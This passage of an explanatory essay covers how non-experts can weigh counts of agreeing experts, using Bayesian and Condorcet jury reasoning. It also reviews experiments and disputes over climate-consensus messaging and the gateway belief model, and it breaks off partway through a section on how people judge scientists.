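# How laypeople use expert agreement and disagreement as evidence

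## What a non-expert can learn from counting experts

People often have to judge technical claims that they lack the training to check. Suppose a woman lives below an old dam and wants to know whether it is sound. She cannot follow the inspection reports, but she learns that five engineers examined the dam and all consider it sound. Like anyone who hears that most climate scientists accept a claim about warming, or that most doctors trust a vaccine, she knows how many experts accept the claim but almost nothing about their reasons. An expert consensus is agreement on a claim by a large majority of the people qualified to judge it. Philosophers have asked how strongly such agreement supports a claim, and psychologists have tested how people respond to it. People now face the same problem when they ask several AI models one question and most of them give the same answer.

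### Five sources of evidence

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) described a novice who hears two experts contradict each other and has no opinion of her own that she could use to decide between them. He listed five kinds of evidence that might help her, without claiming that the list was complete: the arguments the two experts give, the agreement of other experts with one side, appraisals of the two by people who can judge expertise (including credentials), signs of interest or bias, and each expert's past record.

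Most of this evidence is hard to get or hard to use. An expert's argument rests largely on statements that a novice cannot verify, so often the most she can do is notice that one side answers every objection and the other does not. Experts' interests are easier to discover. Goldman cites an analysis of research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. He thought past records might be the best source of all, because laypeople can check some expert answers themselves. For example, anyone in Santa Fe can see whether an eclipse happens there on the day an astronomer predicted. But a juror cannot look up how often each witness has been right. A novice who relies on a count of agreeing experts needs only one number, which a newspaper or a health agency has often already published.

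### What one more expert adds

The likelihood ratio measures the strength of evidence by how much more probable that evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose each engineer judges dams correctly 70% of the time, whether the dam is sound or not. An engineer will then call a sound dam sound with probability 0.7 and an unsound dam sound with probability 0.3, so one favourable verdict has a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33. Evidence with a ratio of 1 would give the woman no reason to change her mind.

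She can use Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, to work out how much this likelihood ratio should change her belief. The rule is simplest when stated in odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Her odds after the evidence (the posterior odds) equal her odds before it (the prior odds) multiplied by the likelihood ratio. If she started at even odds, one favourable verdict raises them to 2.33 to 1, a probability of 70%.

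She may multiply by 2.33 again for the second engineer only if the two verdicts are conditionally independent, meaning that once the truth is fixed, knowing one expert's answer does not help to predict the other's. Among sound dams, for example, the second engineer must say "sound" 70% of the time whatever the first one said. Two competent engineers will still tend to agree, because they are looking at the same dam. If the woman starts at even odds, she should give the second engineer a 50% chance of calling the dam sound, and raise that to 58% after a favourable verdict from the first. Conditional independence allows this connection as long as it comes entirely from the state of the dam.

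Goldman showed that the second expert adds evidence under a weaker condition, which is that she is more likely to share a colleague's belief when it is true than when it is false. An expert who would follow the colleague equally often in both cases adds nothing. An engineer can meet the condition by drilling her own samples, or by checking her colleague's report for faults he never considered and finding that his conclusion still holds.

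### The counting rule

For equally accurate, conditionally independent experts who answer a yes-or-no question, the repeated multiplication reduces to a short formula. Let p be the probability that each expert is right, and suppose that *a* experts accept the claim and *b* reject it. If the claim is true, the probability of exactly these answers is p^a × (1 − p)^b. If it is false, the two exponents change places. Dividing the first expression by the other gives the likelihood ratio, and so:

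**posterior odds = prior odds × (p / (1 − p))^(a − b)**

For the five engineers, p is 0.7 and the margin is 5, so the likelihood ratio is 2.33 to the fifth power, or about 69. If the woman starts with even odds, the odds that the dam is sound become 69 to 1, a probability of about 98.6%. This result depends heavily on her prior. If she had good reason to start at 1%, the same five verdicts would raise the probability to only 41%.

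The philosopher Christian List (2004), in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*, derived this rule by adding the prior probability to an older formula of the French mathematician Condorcet. He pointed out the odd consequence that only the margin matters, not the number of experts or the percentage on each side separately. A jury that splits 507 to 493 has a margin of 14, so its verdict is stronger evidence than a unanimous verdict from a jury of 12. With p at 0.7, the likelihood ratios are about 142,000 and 26,000 respectively. A percentage alone is also not enough to apply the rule, because 80% agreement means a margin of 3 among five experts but 30 among fifty.

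Most people would trust the unanimous twelve more, and there is a good argument for doing so. *A Condorcet Jury Theorem for Unknown Juror Competence* (Romeijn and Atkinson, 2009) compares a jury of ten that votes 10 to 0 with a jury of a hundred that votes 56 to 44. The rule favours the larger jury, because its margin is 12 votes rather than 10. But a nearly even split is a sign that the question is hard and that jurors are not very accurate on it. The paper's model starts with every accuracy between one half and one equally likely, then uses the vote to revise that assumption. On this model, the unanimous ten are right with a probability of 99.95%, and the majority of the divided hundred with a probability of about 88%. List's result still holds for someone who knows how accurate the experts are, but laypeople rarely know this.

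The rule also assumes that experts recognise true and false claims equally well. Suppose engineers pass 90% of sound dams but catch only 60% of unsound ones. A favourable verdict then multiplies the odds that a dam is sound by 0.9/0.4, or 2.25, while an unfavourable verdict divides them by 6, so one dissenter outweighs two engineers who approve. List also worked out this case and found that the margin alone no longer determines how strongly the verdicts support the claim.

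### Condorcet's jury theorem

Condorcet's theorem of 1785 describes how often a majority is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives it in modern form. If the members of a group are right or wrong independently of one another, and each has the same probability, above one half, of being right, then the probability that the majority is right rises with the (odd) size of the group and approaches 1. If each expert in such a group is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time in a group of three, 84% in a group of five and 92% in a group of eleven.

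Someone who plans to follow the majority of five experts has an 84% chance of getting the right answer, before she knows how they will divide. Once she has seen the vote, her confidence should depend on the split. This figure is consistent with the 98.6% that the counting rule gave for five engineers, because that rule applies after the vote is known.

| Split among five experts | Likelihood ratio for the majority's answer | Probability that the majority is right | How often the split occurs |
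|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 69 | 98.6% | 17% |
| 4 to 1 | 12.7 | 92.7% | 39% |
| 3 to 2 | 2.33 | 70% | 44% |

*Values for p = 0.7 and even prior odds.*

The average of the three probabilities, weighted by how often each split occurs, is again 84%. Unanimity is uncommon among experts of this quality, and a 3 to 2 vote is no stronger evidence than one expert's opinion. List pointed out that a person who starts from even odds and learns only which side won, not by how much, should believe the majority of five with a probability of 84%. A report that "most experts agree" is therefore less informative than one that gives the numbers.

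### Ninety-seven against three

Suppose 97 of 100 engineers call the dam sound and three do not, a margin of 94. With p at 0.7, the likelihood ratio is (0.7/0.3)^94, or about 4 × 10^34. Someone who had given the dam a one-in-a-billion chance of being sound would have to become almost certain that it was.

No set of opinions about a dam can justify putting the chance of error at one in 10^34. The engineers may all have relied on one faulty survey of the concrete, or learned the same mistaken formula as students. Such a shared mistake may be unlikely, but it is far more likely than that, and it would lead nearly all of them to agree on a false claim.

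The vote itself also suggests that something is wrong with the assumptions. Independent experts who are right 70% of the time should divide about 70 to 30. The formulas that Romeijn and Atkinson use give an expected margin of 40 among 100 such experts, with a standard deviation of about 9, so a margin of 94 is almost six standard deviations too high. The chance that 97 or more of them would be right is below one in a hundred billion. The question may be easier than it looked, and the experts far more accurate than 70%. That would explain the vote but would not make the certainty any more reasonable. The Romeijn and Atkinson model, which allows for high accuracy but keeps independence, still gives odds of more than 10^25 to 1, so independence cannot hold literally.

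Even experts who have never met can fail to be independent, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, because they share evidence, methods and concepts. When these mislead one person, they tend to mislead the others. The same entry rejects the idea that a very large group becomes infallible, and suggests that theorems with this conclusion "might be seen as arguments against their own premises". In a more realistic version of Condorcet's theorem, the majority's accuracy still rises with group size, but towards a limit below 1. That limit is the probability that the shared circumstances point towards the truth, plus half the probability that they point neither way.

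Philosophers disagree about how far a novice can still rely on numbers. John Pollock suggested to Goldman that, without evidence to the contrary, a novice may treat experts' opinions as independent and simply count them. Goldman replied that people in the same field are very often influenced by the same third parties, and that novices can know this. He thought numbers may justify a novice in joining one side if nearly all experts are on it and she has reason to think each of them is somewhat reliable and partly independent. She may be able to presume this of scientists who criticise one another's work. But he considered such lopsided cases rare, and thought a count is much weaker evidence when the camps are closer in size, because a smaller camp whose members are more reliable and more independent can outweigh a larger one. For example, even if creationists outnumbered evolutionary biologists,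 he would not advise a novice who knew how each group forms its beliefs to side with the creationists.

Goldman's reply to Pollock is a persuasive reason not to apply the formula mechanically, but a weaker reason to ignore a count of 97 to 3. When experts are only partly independent, each one's testimony still adds some evidence, so the woman below the dam would be unwise to count the 97 engineers as one unless she knew they had all relied on the same work.

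The value of expert agreement therefore depends on how accurate the experts are and how much their errors have in common. Experiments can test how people judge that value by varying the number of experts or the sources they draw on. What moves people to change a belief or to act has to be studied separately, because a person can accept that the evidence is strong and do nothing about it. The woman might give too much credit to five engineers who had all read one report, or too little to five who had each drilled their own samples. In either case, she might decide to move house only when her neighbours did.

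## The 97% climate message and the gateway belief model

Most experiments on how people respond to a count of experts concern the climate, and many tell participants, in nearly the same words, that 97% of climate scientists have concluded that human-caused climate change is happening. Psychologists use the term "consensus message" for a statement of what share of experts accept a claim. The 97% message greatly changes people's beliefs about scientists and slightly changes their beliefs about the climate. Researchers still dispute whether the first change causes the second, and whether the message makes people want more action on climate change.

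### Where the figure comes from

Three studies measured scientific agreement on human-caused warming in different ways, and all found about 97%. Doran and Zimmerman (2009) asked earth scientists whether human activity significantly affects global temperatures. Of the 77 climate specialists who answered and published mostly on climate change, 75 said yes. Anderegg and colleagues (2010) classified researchers by the reports and public statements they had put their names to, and found that 97 to 98% of those who published most on the climate accepted human-caused warming. Cook and colleagues (2013) rated the abstracts of nearly 12,000 papers. About two thirds took no position on the cause of warming, and 97% of the rest endorsed a human cause. Later reviews found higher figures, and *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024) gives a range of 97 to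 99.9% for the peer-reviewed literature.

The counting rule fails here for the same reason as with the 97 engineers, but the three studies support one another on the narrower question of whether the consensus exists. A poll can mislead if sceptics decline to answer, and a count of abstracts if the raters misread them, but neither error makes the other more likely.

Much of the public thinks climate scientists are far more divided than they are. Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2015), in *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief*, cite a 2014 survey in which only 12% of Americans said that 90% or more of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. In their own experiment, Americans' perceived consensus (the share of experts a layperson believes accept a claim) averaged 67% before participants saw any message. Recent averages in six European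 countries range from 65% in the United Kingdom to 71% in Ireland.

### The model and its tests

In an early experiment, Lewandowsky, Gignac and Vaughan (2013) tested a consensus message on a convenience sample of Australians (people who were easy to recruit rather than a cross-section of the public). Participants who saw the message were more likely to accept that human activity is causing climate change. The message also offset the tendency of people with free-market views to doubt this.

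Van der Linden and colleagues then proposed a fuller account of what happens after someone reads such a message. Their gateway belief model is a chain:

**consensus message → perceived consensus → belief that climate change is happening, belief that humans cause it, and worry → support for action**

In this original version, perceived consensus affects support for action only through the two beliefs and worry. The beliefs also affect worry, so perceived consensus can affect support by several routes.

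To test the model, the researchers recruited 1,104 Americans online. Ten groups saw the 97% figure in different forms, such as a plain sentence, a pie chart or a metaphor. A control group read unrelated news, including a story about a Star Wars cartoon. Everyone answered the same questions before and after. They estimated the percentage of climate scientists who have concluded that human-caused climate change is happening. On scales from 0 to 100, they then rated how strongly they believed that climate change is happening, how much of it humans cause if it is happening, how worried they were about it, and whether people should do less or more to reduce it.

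Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach (2019), in *The gateway belief model*, repeated the test with 6,301 Americans, half of them in the control group. To hide the purpose, they mixed the climate questions with others about drunk driving laws and the Apple Watch, and told participants they would see a random statement from a large database of media statements. Everyone in the message group actually read the same 97% sentence, this time about "global warming", while the control group sorted words.

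| Measure | 2015: mean before and after | 2019: change in message group | 2019: change in control group | 2019: effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived consensus (%) | 67.0 → 79.7 | +16.8 | +0.6 | 0.88 |
| Belief that it is happening | 73.1 → 77.0 | +0.21 | +0.08 | 0.14 |
| Belief that humans cause it | 64.0 → 68.0 | +0.27 | +0.07 | 0.23 |
| Worry | 62.8 → 67.3 | +0.28 | +0.18 | 0.11 |
| Support for action | 75.2 → 76.9 | +0.11 | +0.03 | 0.09 |

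*All scales run from 0 to 100 in 2015. In 2019 they run from 1 to 7, except for perceived consensus.*

The effect size is the difference between the two groups' average changes, divided by the standard deviation of those changes. By this measure, the effect on perceived consensus in 2019 was almost ten times the effect on support for action. Support rose by only 0.08 points more in the message group than in the control group, on a seven-point scale. All five differences were statistically significant, though the smallest was significant largely because the sample was large.

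### What a mediation analysis estimates

The table shows what the message changed, but not whether perceived consensus was the cause of the other changes. Psychologists use mediation analysis to estimate how much of an effect passes through a variable in the middle, which they call the mediator. In its simplest form the method divides the total effect of a message into two parts:

**total effect = direct effect + (effect of message on mediator × effect of mediator on outcome)**

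Suppose a message raises perceived consensus by 10 points and, among people who saw the same message, each extra point of perceived consensus goes with 0.1 points more worry. The estimated effect on worry through perceived consensus is then 10 × 0.1 = 1 point. If the message raises worry by 3 points in total, the remaining 2 points are the direct effect, which covers every route the model leaves out.

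The coefficients that van der Linden and colleagues published in 2015 allow the same calculation for the whole chain. The message raised perceived consensus by 12.8 points relative to the control group. Each of those points was associated with 0.12 points more belief that climate change is happening, 0.15 points more belief that humans cause it, and about 0.10 points more worry, including the routes through the beliefs. Each point of worry was associated with 0.19 points more support for action, and each point of either belief with 0.08 points more. Multiplying along each route and adding the results gives 0.04 points of support per point of perceived consensus, or about half a point out of 100 for the whole message. So even if every link is causal, the chain had very little effect on support in this experiment.

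### Kahan's reanalysis

The legal scholar Dan Kahan obtained the 2015 data and objected in *The “Gateway Belief” illusion* (2017) that the published results would mislead readers. Only the first row of before-and-after means in the original table describes people who saw the message. The other rows combine them with the control group, whose answers also rose. A reader could easily credit the message with a 3.9-point rise in the belief that climate change is happening, but that average also includes people in the control group who had read about Star Wars.

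Kahan then compared the groups. Support for action rose 2.1 points more in the message group than in the control group, and the belief that climate change is happening rose 2.5 points more. Neither difference was statistically significant. If the message had no effect on support, a gap at least as large as the one observed would occur by chance about 11% of the time. The message did significantly raise worry and the belief that humans cause climate change, but it explained less than 1% of the variation in how much people changed their answers. Kahan also calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how probable the data are under two statistical models. The data on support were nine times more probable under a model with no effect than under one with an effect.

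In *Gateway illusion or cultural cognition confusion?*, van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach (2017) replied that mediation does not require a significant total effect, a view now common among statisticians who work on the method. The effects of two routes can cancel out, and an effect at the end of a long chain can be too small to detect even when each link is detectable. Van der Linden and his colleagues also accused Kahan of comparing only the answers people gave afterwards, which wastes the information in their earlier answers. That charge is only partly fair, because the 2.1-point and 2.5-point gaps are differences between changes in people's answers.

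Their most useful point was that the experiment had 989 people in the message groups and only 115 in the control group, so it could not measure the difference between them precisely. If the true effect on support was as small as the one they later found in 2019, a study with these groups would have had about a 15% chance of producing a significant result. The lack of one is therefore weak evidence that the effect is zero. Other tests on the same data did find a difference. For example, the change in support was above the median for 40% of people in the message groups and 21% of those in the control group.

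Kahan had anticipated the appeal to a larger sample, and called it poor practice to add participants until a trivial effect becomes significant. His criticism applies to reporting only whether a result is significant, but a larger sample also gives a more precise estimate of the effect's size. In van der Linden and colleagues' 2019 replication, the Bayes factor for support was 13 in favour of an effect, so there probably is one. The same data confirm Kahan's view that it is tiny, since the 0.08-point gain equals about 5% of the standard deviation of people's opinions on the question.

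Defenders of consensus messages reply that reading one sentence once is a very weak treatment, and that small shifts can matter across a whole population. Their reply is reasonable, but it assumes that the shifts last or that repeating the message adds to them, and neither experiment tested either assumption.

### Which links rest on randomisation

Another of Kahan's objections does not depend on sample size. The researchers randomly assigned who saw the message, but they could not randomly assign how much each person's perceived consensus changed. Comparing the groups shows that the message caused the changes in the first table. The evidence for the later links in the chain is a correlation, in which people whose answers to one question changed more also tended to change their answers to another.

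| Link in the 2019 model | Evidence | Standardised coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Message → perceived consensus | Randomisation | 0.40 |
| Perceived consensus → belief that it is happening | Correlation | 0.13 |
| Perceived consensus → belief that humans cause it | Correlation | 0.22 |
| Perceived consensus → worry | Correlation | 0.10 |
| Perceived consensus → support for action | Correlation | 0.06 |
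| Belief that it is happening → support for action | Correlation | 0.03 |
| Belief that humans cause it → support for action | Correlation | 0.04 |
| Worry → support for action | Correlation | 0.20 |

*A coefficient of 0.20 means that a change one standard deviation larger in the first variable went with a change 0.20 standard deviations larger in the second.*

A participant who trusts scientists might raise her estimate of scientific agreement to 97% after reading the message, and also start to worry because the message reminded her of a danger. A participant who distrusts scientists might ignore the message and change neither answer. Across many people like these, perceived consensus and worry would rise together even if neither affected the other. The mediation analysis would then attribute worry caused by the reminder to perceived consensus, and could make a real direct effect of the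 message on worry seem to disappear.

Van der Linden and colleagues replied that their model is not merely correlational, because it uses changes in each person's answers during an experiment. They also said they had tested direct paths from the message to the later variables and left them out because they were not significant. In the 2019 data, these paths were again not significant once the model included perceived consensus. Using changes removes the influence of anything that affects a person's answers equally before and after the message, such as a lasting tendency to worry, but it leaves in differences in how people react to the message, as in the example of the two participants. The model fits the data well, but so might one in which the message affects perceived consensus and worry separately.

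It is also uncertain whether the estimates measure belief. According to Kahan, almost a third of the people in the 2015 message groups answered exactly 97% afterwards. Some may have changed their minds about how many scientists agree, and others may only have repeated the number they had read. Dixon (2016) found that showing people an unrelated high number did not raise their estimates, so they were not drifting towards any large figure. They could still have remembered the relevant figure and repeated it without believing it.

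### Evidence from New Zealand students

Two New Zealand psychologists, Kerr and Wilson, have tested the link between perceived consensus and belief with an experiment and by following people over time. In the experiment, reported in *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change* (2018), they gave psychology students a message that either 97% or 63% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change, or no message about the climate. The students' average estimate of this agreement was about 79% beforehand. It rose to 92% after the 97% message, fell to 67% after the 63% message and hardly moved in the control group.

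A parallel message that 97% of food scientists consider genetically modified food safe to eat raised the students' average estimate from 57% to 87%. On both topics, the 97% message also increased the students' own agreement with the claim, which Kerr and Wilson attributed to perceived consensus on the basis of a mediation analysis. But they warned that a single message may have a limited impact. They randomised the number in the message, which is closer to randomising perceived consensus than a simple comparison with a control group, though the students still decided how far to believe the number.

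The second study, also from 2018, was a cross-lagged panel study. Researchers using this design ask the same people the same questions on several occasions, then test whether earlier answers to one question predict later answers to another, after accounting for earlier answers to that second question. Kerr and Wilson followed students for several months and found that belief in human-caused climate change predicted later perceived consensus, but not the reverse. This suggests that part of the correlation in ordinary surveys exists because people who accept climate change come to assume that scientists do too.

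The two results are compatible. Nobody in the panel study received a consensus message, so the students' estimates may have changed too little, or for too many unrelated reasons, to have much effect on their beliefs. The experiment supplied new information and measured its effect within minutes. Perceived consensus could therefore have a weaker role than the word "gateway" suggests. It could influence belief when someone learns a surprising figure, without explaining why people's beliefs differ in everyday life.

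### Belief without support for policy

Even if a message changes people's beliefs, it may not change which policies they support. In an American experiment by Deryugina and Shurchkov (2016), participants who had just read a consensus message rated it more likely that human activity is causing climate change, but were no more supportive of policies to reduce it. Six months later, their beliefs no longer differed significantly from their beliefs before the message. Bolsen and Druckman (2017) also found no effect on support for climate policy.

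Van der Linden and colleagues responded in their 2019 paper that the gateway belief model predicts an indirect effect on support, and that some of the studies critics cite did not measure every variable needed to test for it. They also argued that earlier experiments were too small to detect the effect. This second argument is convincing for effects on support, because a simple comparison would need about 1,900 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as theirs. But sample size does not explain why a change in belief that was detectable on the day was no longer detectable after six months.

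The questions also differ. The gateway experiments asked whether "people" should do more or less to reduce climate change, and the average answer was already 75 out of 100 before anyone saw a message. Someone can agree that people should do more and still reject a carbon tax. Later evidence on support is mixed. *A meta-analytic structural equation analysis of the Gateway Belief Model* (2025) combines earlier tests of the chain and concludes that highlighting the consensus increases support for action, while the 27-country study found no direct effect. All these results are survey answers, which can change without any change in behaviour such as voting or getting vaccinated.

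### People who decide for themselves who is an expert

A consensus message can work only if the audience accepts that the people counted are experts. Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman (2011) described imaginary scientists with impressive credentials to American participants, and varied each scientist's position on a disputed risk such as climate change. Participants were more likely to call a scientist an expert when he took the position common among people with their own cultural values. People who judge experts this way will also miscount them. Two neighbours who hear the same ten scientists can each conclude that most real experts agree with her, because each discounts those who disagree with her. The researchers' broader theory, cultural cognition, implies that a consensus message could push people with opposing values further apart.

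The gateway experiments did not find this. In the 2019 replication, the message raised perceived consensus among conservatives, moderates and liberals, and most among conservatives. Van der Linden and colleagues suggest that people find it less threatening to revise an estimate of what scientists think than to revise their own worldview. Conservatives also had more room to move towards 97%, since they started at 62% and liberals at 76%. The message had about the same effect on each group's own beliefs about the climate, worry and support for action. Kahan found the same pattern among Republicans and Democrats in the 2015 data. The message seems to have narrowed the political gap over what scientists believe more than the gap over the climate itself.

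Some studies found a backfire effect, in which a message pushes people away from the claim. Cook and Lewandowsky (2016) reported one among Americans with strong free-market views, although Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker (2017) did not find it again in a larger American sample. Both sides of the dispute cite Bolsen and Druckman's experiment. Kahan emphasises that the message backfired among politically sophisticated Republicans, while van der Linden and colleagues emphasise that it raised perceived consensus in every partisan group. The two findings are compatible, because a person can accept that scientists agree and still reject their conclusion.

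The 2011 findings are therefore better evidence of how people estimate expert agreement on their own than of how they respond to a figure someone gives them. Readers who see a percentage in a news report do not have to decide which scientists qualify as experts. They can still ask who did the counting, and reject the whole figure if they distrust that source.

### When misinformation lowers perceived consensus

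If raising perceived consensus increases support for action, lowering it should reduce that support. *The gateway (mis)belief model* (Logemann, Rode and colleagues, 2025) tested this with data from two earlier American experiments. Both had used a web page about the Oregon petition, which claims that 31,487 American scientists, 9,029 of them with doctorates, have signed a statement denying human-caused climate change. The researchers did not register their analysis in advance, so they could have chosen their method after the data were available.

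In the first experiment, 207 people saw a pie chart with the 97% figure, and about half of them saw the petition a week later. Perceived consensus was then 83% in the petition group and 90% among those who had seen only the chart. The petition group also believed slightly less strongly that climate change is happening. The other differences were not significant, and neither was any indirect effect through perceived consensus. The study had so few participants that it was unlikely to detect an indirect effect. Seeing the chart first may also have made people less susceptible to the petition.

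The second experiment compared 392 people who saw only the petition with 363 who solved a word puzzle. After adjustment for people's earlier answers, perceived consensus was 63% in the petition group and 72% in the control group. The petition also reduced worry, support for action and both beliefs. Adjusted support averaged 5.24 in the petition group and 5.44 in the control group on a seven-point scale. The original researchers had assigned people to the two groups at random, so this is good evidence that the petition caused the declines.

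The evidence for the chain is weaker. People whose perceived consensus fell more also lost more support for action, but they did not show significantly larger drops in belief or worry, which the model places between the two. In the analysis, indirect routes accounted for a 0.05 decline in support on the standardised scale, and the direct effect accounted for 0.09. A direct effect is easy to understand because the page denies that humans are changing the climate as well as disputing the consensus.

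When Logemann and colleagues combined the two experiments with a third dataset (1,668 people in total), more of the links became significant. Falls in perceived consensus correlated with falls in worry, in support and in the belief that humans cause climate change, but still not in the belief that it is happening. The researchers suggest that their mostly liberal participants held firmer beliefs than the general public, or that misinformation may not simply reverse the effect of a consensus message. These correlations have the same weakness as those in the original model, because a participant who found the petition persuasive could have lowered several answers at once.

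The fall in perceived consensus also shows how easily people can misread a count. The number of signatures sounds large, but people can't turn it into a percentage without knowing how many American scientists there are, and it doesn't show how many signers study the climate. 97% of climate specialists can agree while tens of thousands of scientists in other fields dissent.

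## The climate message in 27 countries

Most experiments on the consensus message have used American participants. In the summer of 2023, Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues tested the message in 27 countries on six continents (*A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*). They recruited 10,527 participants, mostly unpaid, through mailing lists, social media and word of mouth. National samples ranged from 9 people in Lebanon to 634 in Germany. About two thirds of participants had a university degree and a third were students, so the samples do not represent the population of any country.

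The researchers advertised the survey as being about popular news topics to avoid attracting people with strong opinions on the climate. Participants first estimated what percentage of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening, and what percentage agree that it is a crisis. A random third then read that 97% of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening. Another third read this and also that 88% agree that climate change is a crisis. The control group read that 97% of dentists recommend brushing your teeth twice a day, so any general tendency to give higher estimates after seeing a high number would have affected them too. After reading a paragraph about the film *Dune 2* as a distraction, participants gave both estimates again. They also rated their own beliefs, worry and support for action for the first time, on seven-point scales.

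Before the message, participants thought on average that 85% of climate scientists accept human-caused climate change. National averages ranged from 76% in the Chinese sample to almost 90% in the German one. These volunteers were much better informed than the Americans in the 2015 gateway experiment, whose average started at 67%, so there were only 12 points of error to correct instead of 30.

### The size of the effects

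The researchers reported each effect as Cohen's d, an effect size like those from 2019 but based on people's answers instead of changes in those answers. If answers typically differ from the average by 20 points, a d of 0.5 means that the groups are 10 points apart. If you pick one person at random from each group, the one who read the message will give the higher answer about 63% of the time when d is 0.47 and about 53% of the time when d is 0.10, compared with 50% if the message has no effect. These percentages assume that answers follow a bell curve.

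| Measure | 97% message: d (95% interval) | 97% message plus crisis sentence: d (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived consensus | 0.47 (0.41 to 0.52) | 0.47 (0.41 to 0.52) |
| Belief that climate change is happening | 0.06 (0.01 to 0.12) | 0.07 (0.02 to 0.12) |
| Belief that humans cause it | 0.10 (0.04 to 0.15) | 0.09 (0.04 to 0.15) |
| Belief that it is a crisis | 0.06 (0.01 to 0.11) | 0.04 (−0.01 to 0.09) |
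| Worry | 0.05 (−0.01 to 0.10) | 0.04 (−0.01 to 0.08) |
| Support for public action | 0.02 (−0.03 to 0.08) | 0.02 (−0.02 to 0.07) |

*Each message group compared with the control group.*

The interval for worry just includes zero, but the researchers relied mainly on Bayes factors. The data on worry were five times more probable under a model with an effect than under one without. For support, the Bayes factor slightly favoured no effect. The 2019 American replication had found that support increased by about 0.05 standard deviations. That lies inside the new interval, so the 27-country result is compatible with either a very small effect on support or none.

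The crisis sentence raised readers' estimates of how many scientists call climate change a crisis (d = 0.23), but it did not make them more worried or supportive than readers of the original message. Their average estimate was already 84%, so they had little to learn from the added sentence.

### Other large tests

These effects are close to the average of earlier experiments. In *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science*, Van Stekelenburg, Schaap and colleagues (2022) used methods registered in advance to combine 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccination. Reading a consensus message once raised perceived consensus by 0.55 and belief in the scientific claim by 0.12, on a scale almost identical to Cohen's d. The effects for climate change and genetically modified food were very similar, but too few experiments covered vaccination to draw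 a conclusion.

A larger experiment seems at first to conflict with the 27-country study. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) compared 11 short interventions among 59,440 people in 63 countries. Each condition had about 5,000 people, and the control group read a passage from *Great Expectations*. People in the consensus condition read that 99% of climate scientists agree, and saw a pie chart of that figure. Participants then rated four statements about climate change and nine policies, including carbon taxes, and could earn real trees for a planting project by searching pages of numbers.

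The intervention that raised belief most, by making climate change feel closer to home, added only 2.3 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The consensus message had a smaller effect. In *The differential impact of climate interventions along the political divide*, Berkebile-Weinberg, Goldwert and colleagues (2024) split most of the same participants into a more liberal and a more conservative half within each country. The consensus message did not significantly raise belief or policy support in either half.

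The conflict with the 27-country experiment is smaller than it looks. Only one of the four belief statements was about whether humans are changing the climate. The others were about whether climate change is a threat or an emergency, or whether action is necessary to avoid a catastrophe, and people can learn that scientists agree on the cause without changing their minds about those. Splitting the sample by politics also left only about 2,100 people in each half of each condition. A comparison of that size has roughly an even chance of detecting an effect of 0.06, so a nonsignificant result does little to rule out effects as small as those in the 27-country study.

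The procedures differed too. Većkalov and colleagues asked people to estimate the figure before revealing it, because seeing how far off they were makes the message more effective. In the 63-country experiment, people only read the figure. Asking questions beforehand can also distort the results. In *Effects of consensus messages and political ideology on climate change attitudes*, Chinn and Hart (2021) examined the effect of asking people about their climate beliefs before the message. They found that the message raised estimates of scientific agreement, but that its total effects on the other main measures were probably an artifact of the study design. The 27-country experiment avoided part of this problem by asking about personal beliefs only once, at the end.

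Vlasceanu and colleagues also mention that the consensus message raised policy support by 9% in Romania and lowered it by 5% in Canada. Because participants were spread over 12 conditions, only about 35 Romanians and 100 Canadians can have read it. With samples this small, some of the 63 countries will show differences this large by chance. The 27-country study tested for national differences directly and found that the message raised perceived consensus in every country, though by different amounts. It found no sign that the effects on beliefs, worry or support varied between countries.

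### Why beliefs move less than estimates

The same sentence moved people's estimates of scientific agreement about five times as far as their belief that humans cause climate change. This may be partly because some people copied the number without believing it, as in the 2015 experiment. The paragraph about *Dune 2* was too short to make people forget the figure, so the d of 0.47 probably overstates how much they changed their minds about scientific agreement. But belief that climate change is happening rose most among people whose first estimates were lowest, as one would expect if the figure was news to them and they did more than repeat it. The same pattern did not appear for belief in a human cause, worry or support.

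Beliefs may also have had little room to rise. In the 63-country experiment they averaged 86 out of 100 without any intervention, and many of the interventions worked best on people who were unsure. High starting beliefs must limit the average increase among educated volunteers. They cannot be the main reason, though, because the American participants of 2015 started at 73 out of 100 on the reality of climate change and also moved little. The explanation fits genetically modified food less well, since many people doubt that it is safe and the average effect on belief is still small. Room to rise does seem to affect whether a message works at all. *When experts matter*, a set of survey experiments with 5,087 people in Spain, found that a consensus message strengthened the belief that genetically modified organisms are safe, where misperceptions were common, but that no version of the message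 changed beliefs about vaccines.

In the 27-country experiment, people with the least trust in climate scientists changed their estimates of scientific agreement the most, because they had started further below 97%. If distrust were the obstacle, they should have changed them the least. The researchers ran this test only for estimates of agreement, so distrust could still affect whether people think the scientists are right.

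The figure may also have carried little new information about the climate. Suppose a woman has no view of her own on the climate but sees a one-in-ten chance that a shared problem, such as a flawed temperature record, would lead most climate scientists to the same wrong answer. If a shared mistake would be as likely as the truth to produce a large majority, whatever its exact size, she should be 90% confident in the majority's answer whether 85% or 97% of scientists hold it. Learning that the share is 97% rather than 85% would correct her estimate of scientists' agreement without changing her opinion about the climate. This explanation fits the volunteers in the 27-country study well because most of them already knew that a large majority of scientists agreed. It fits less well for someone who thought scientists were evenly divided.

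### What the percentage tells people about scientists

The woman in this example has a fixed opinion of scientists and uses it to interpret the percentage. Orchinik, Dubey and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from and about scientists*, proposed that people also use the percentage to judge the scientists. In their model, a scientist's answer depends on two traits, bias and skill. Bias is the chance that a scientist will express a position whatever the evidence shows. Skill is the chance that an unbiased scientist will find the truth.

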